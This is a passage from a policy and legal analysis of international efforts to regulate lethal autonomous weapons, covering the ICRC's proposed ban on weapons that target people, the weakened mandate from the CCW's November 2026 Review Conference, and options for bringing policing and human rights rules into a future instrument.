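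This ban would settle much of the question without requiring anyone to measure how much danger the attacker was in. An autonomous weapon could not attack the man in the farmhouse, awake or asleep, so a person would have to decide whether to kill him or send soldiers to arrest him. If states applied the ban at their borders too, the robot sentry could not carry a gun that it fires at people by itself. The rule would be the same for both sides, and a commander could not avoid it by putting a patrol in danger. Inspectors could check compliance with much of it from a weapon's design and the targets its makers programmed it to recognise.

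The ban would still allow many attacks. A Reaper crew could kill a man in his sleep, since a person decides on that attack. An autonomous weapon could destroy a tank with a conscript inside, although the ban would protect him from that weapon once he had climbed out and run. If "specific group of targets" has the meaning the chair recorded, the ban may also not cover a weapon that homes in on soldiers whom people have already selected.

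An army that is losing soldiers every day would have the strongest objection. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, the ban would stop its pilot from letting the software choose a soldier to attack, even one taking part in an assault on the pilot's own position. The ban's wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, whose recent history is discouraging. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left that treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

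The other objection is that software may become better than frightened soldiers at identifying fighters. The ICRC would have to reply that recognising a fighter is only part of the task, because the weapon must also notice when he has surrendered or is badly wounded. Sri Lanka's delegate argued in September that machines cannot identify surrender. Some captures in Ukraine show how unusual a surrender can look, so the ICRC has the stronger argument for now, though better software could weaken it.

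The ICRC supported the September text without making either rule a condition. It urged states to begin negotiations on the draft as it stood and to add the rules to any binding instrument. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in a briefing that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on that basis.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. The campaign Stop Killer Robots headlined its own count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

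The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia contended that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and it blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the week. Løvold favours a treaty, but gives enough detail for readers to see what changed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a deadline of one year.
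2. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the sign that states disagree. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law.
4. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
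5. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced the first and the second had gone.

States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do so, and the states will then decide whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

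The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters most for the ICRC's proposal, which consists of one prohibition and one restriction. Under the new mandate, a state can still propose a ban on weapons that target people. But opponents can point out that the conference considered a mandate to draft prohibitions and dropped it, and any opposing state can veto the result. The mandate also leaves the CCW's scope unchanged, so the convention still does not cover police and border forces.

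### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has no such limit on its subjects and takes decisions by vote. In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* of 1 December 2025, it affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and named both the law of war and human rights law. This is the explicit reference that Human Rights Watch wanted and the CCW's experts did not adopt. The Assembly also called for a comprehensive approach covering legal, ethical, humanitarian, technological and security questions. Earlier that year, it had arranged informal consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW.

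So far the Assembly has used this freedom cautiously. In the same resolution, it stressed the urgency of dealing with these weapons within the CCW and called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". It did not mention policing or borders. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, though they can be evidence of what states believe the law to be.

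The UN General Assembly could also start negotiations on a treaty, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference, and the Assembly adopted that treaty by a vote a few days later. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted this way could cover police forces from the start. But it would bind only the states that join, and the leading military powers might not. The United States has also become less willing to discuss these subjects in New York. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It had supported a similar one the year before.

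Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to look outside the CCW. They could negotiate in both places, since a slow consensus process in Geneva does not prevent a faster one elsewhere. But governments that dislike the faster process may use the Geneva talks as a reason to stay out of it.

### How drafters could bring the policing rules in

The smallest change would be to copy the Assembly's language and require states to use autonomous weapons in accordance with "applicable international law, including human rights law". The word "applicable" should reassure states that the clause adds no new duty. However, Israel has already objected to something weaker, and the United States would probably see the clause as an attempt to settle the dispute over whether human rights law covers people outside its territory. The gain would also be modest, because the clause would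 not specify when the policing rules apply.

Drafters could instead write a rule for law enforcement that bars police, border guards and soldiers doing police work from letting a machine use potentially lethal force unless a person has decided that this particular individual must be stopped. That is close to Heyns's position, and it would cover the sentry at the fence. A weapons treaty can treat war and policing differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control. Under the CCW, opponents would reply that the treaty does not cover policing, and they would have a good case. A CCW clause could do little more than confirm that nothing in the instrument permits such use. The full rule would need a treaty from the General Assembly or from a group of willing states.

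Weapon reviews could be a less conspicuous way to bring in human rights law. Many states already have to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it. The instrument could require them to check an autonomous weapon against human rights law too whenever their police or border forces might acquire it. The December draft's reference to "international law" as a whole nearly allows this already. But states review their weapons in private. Türkiye, which has not joined the 1977 treaty that requires such reviews, also insisted in September that each state should conduct them according to its own obligations.

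None of these clauses mentions the attacker's safety. If drafters wanted it to count, the most promising place would be the word "feasible". A clause could require an attacker to consider whether its personnel are in significant danger when deciding which precautions are feasible. If they are not, the attacker would normally have to keep a person watching the weapon, wait for a clearer view, and be able to call off the attack if someone surrenders. This would build on existing law and on terms the American delegation already uses, and would avoid a fixed threshold at which a fighter suddenly gains or loses protection.

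The United States might still object that the clause turns a flexible judgement into a fixed list. Ukraine could worry about operations like its attack on the Russian air bases, when its drone pilots were safe but had only minutes before the defenders reacted. The word "normally" would leave room for such cases. The clause would mainly help civilians and people trying to surrender, and operators who had taken these precautions could still kill the man in the farmhouse.
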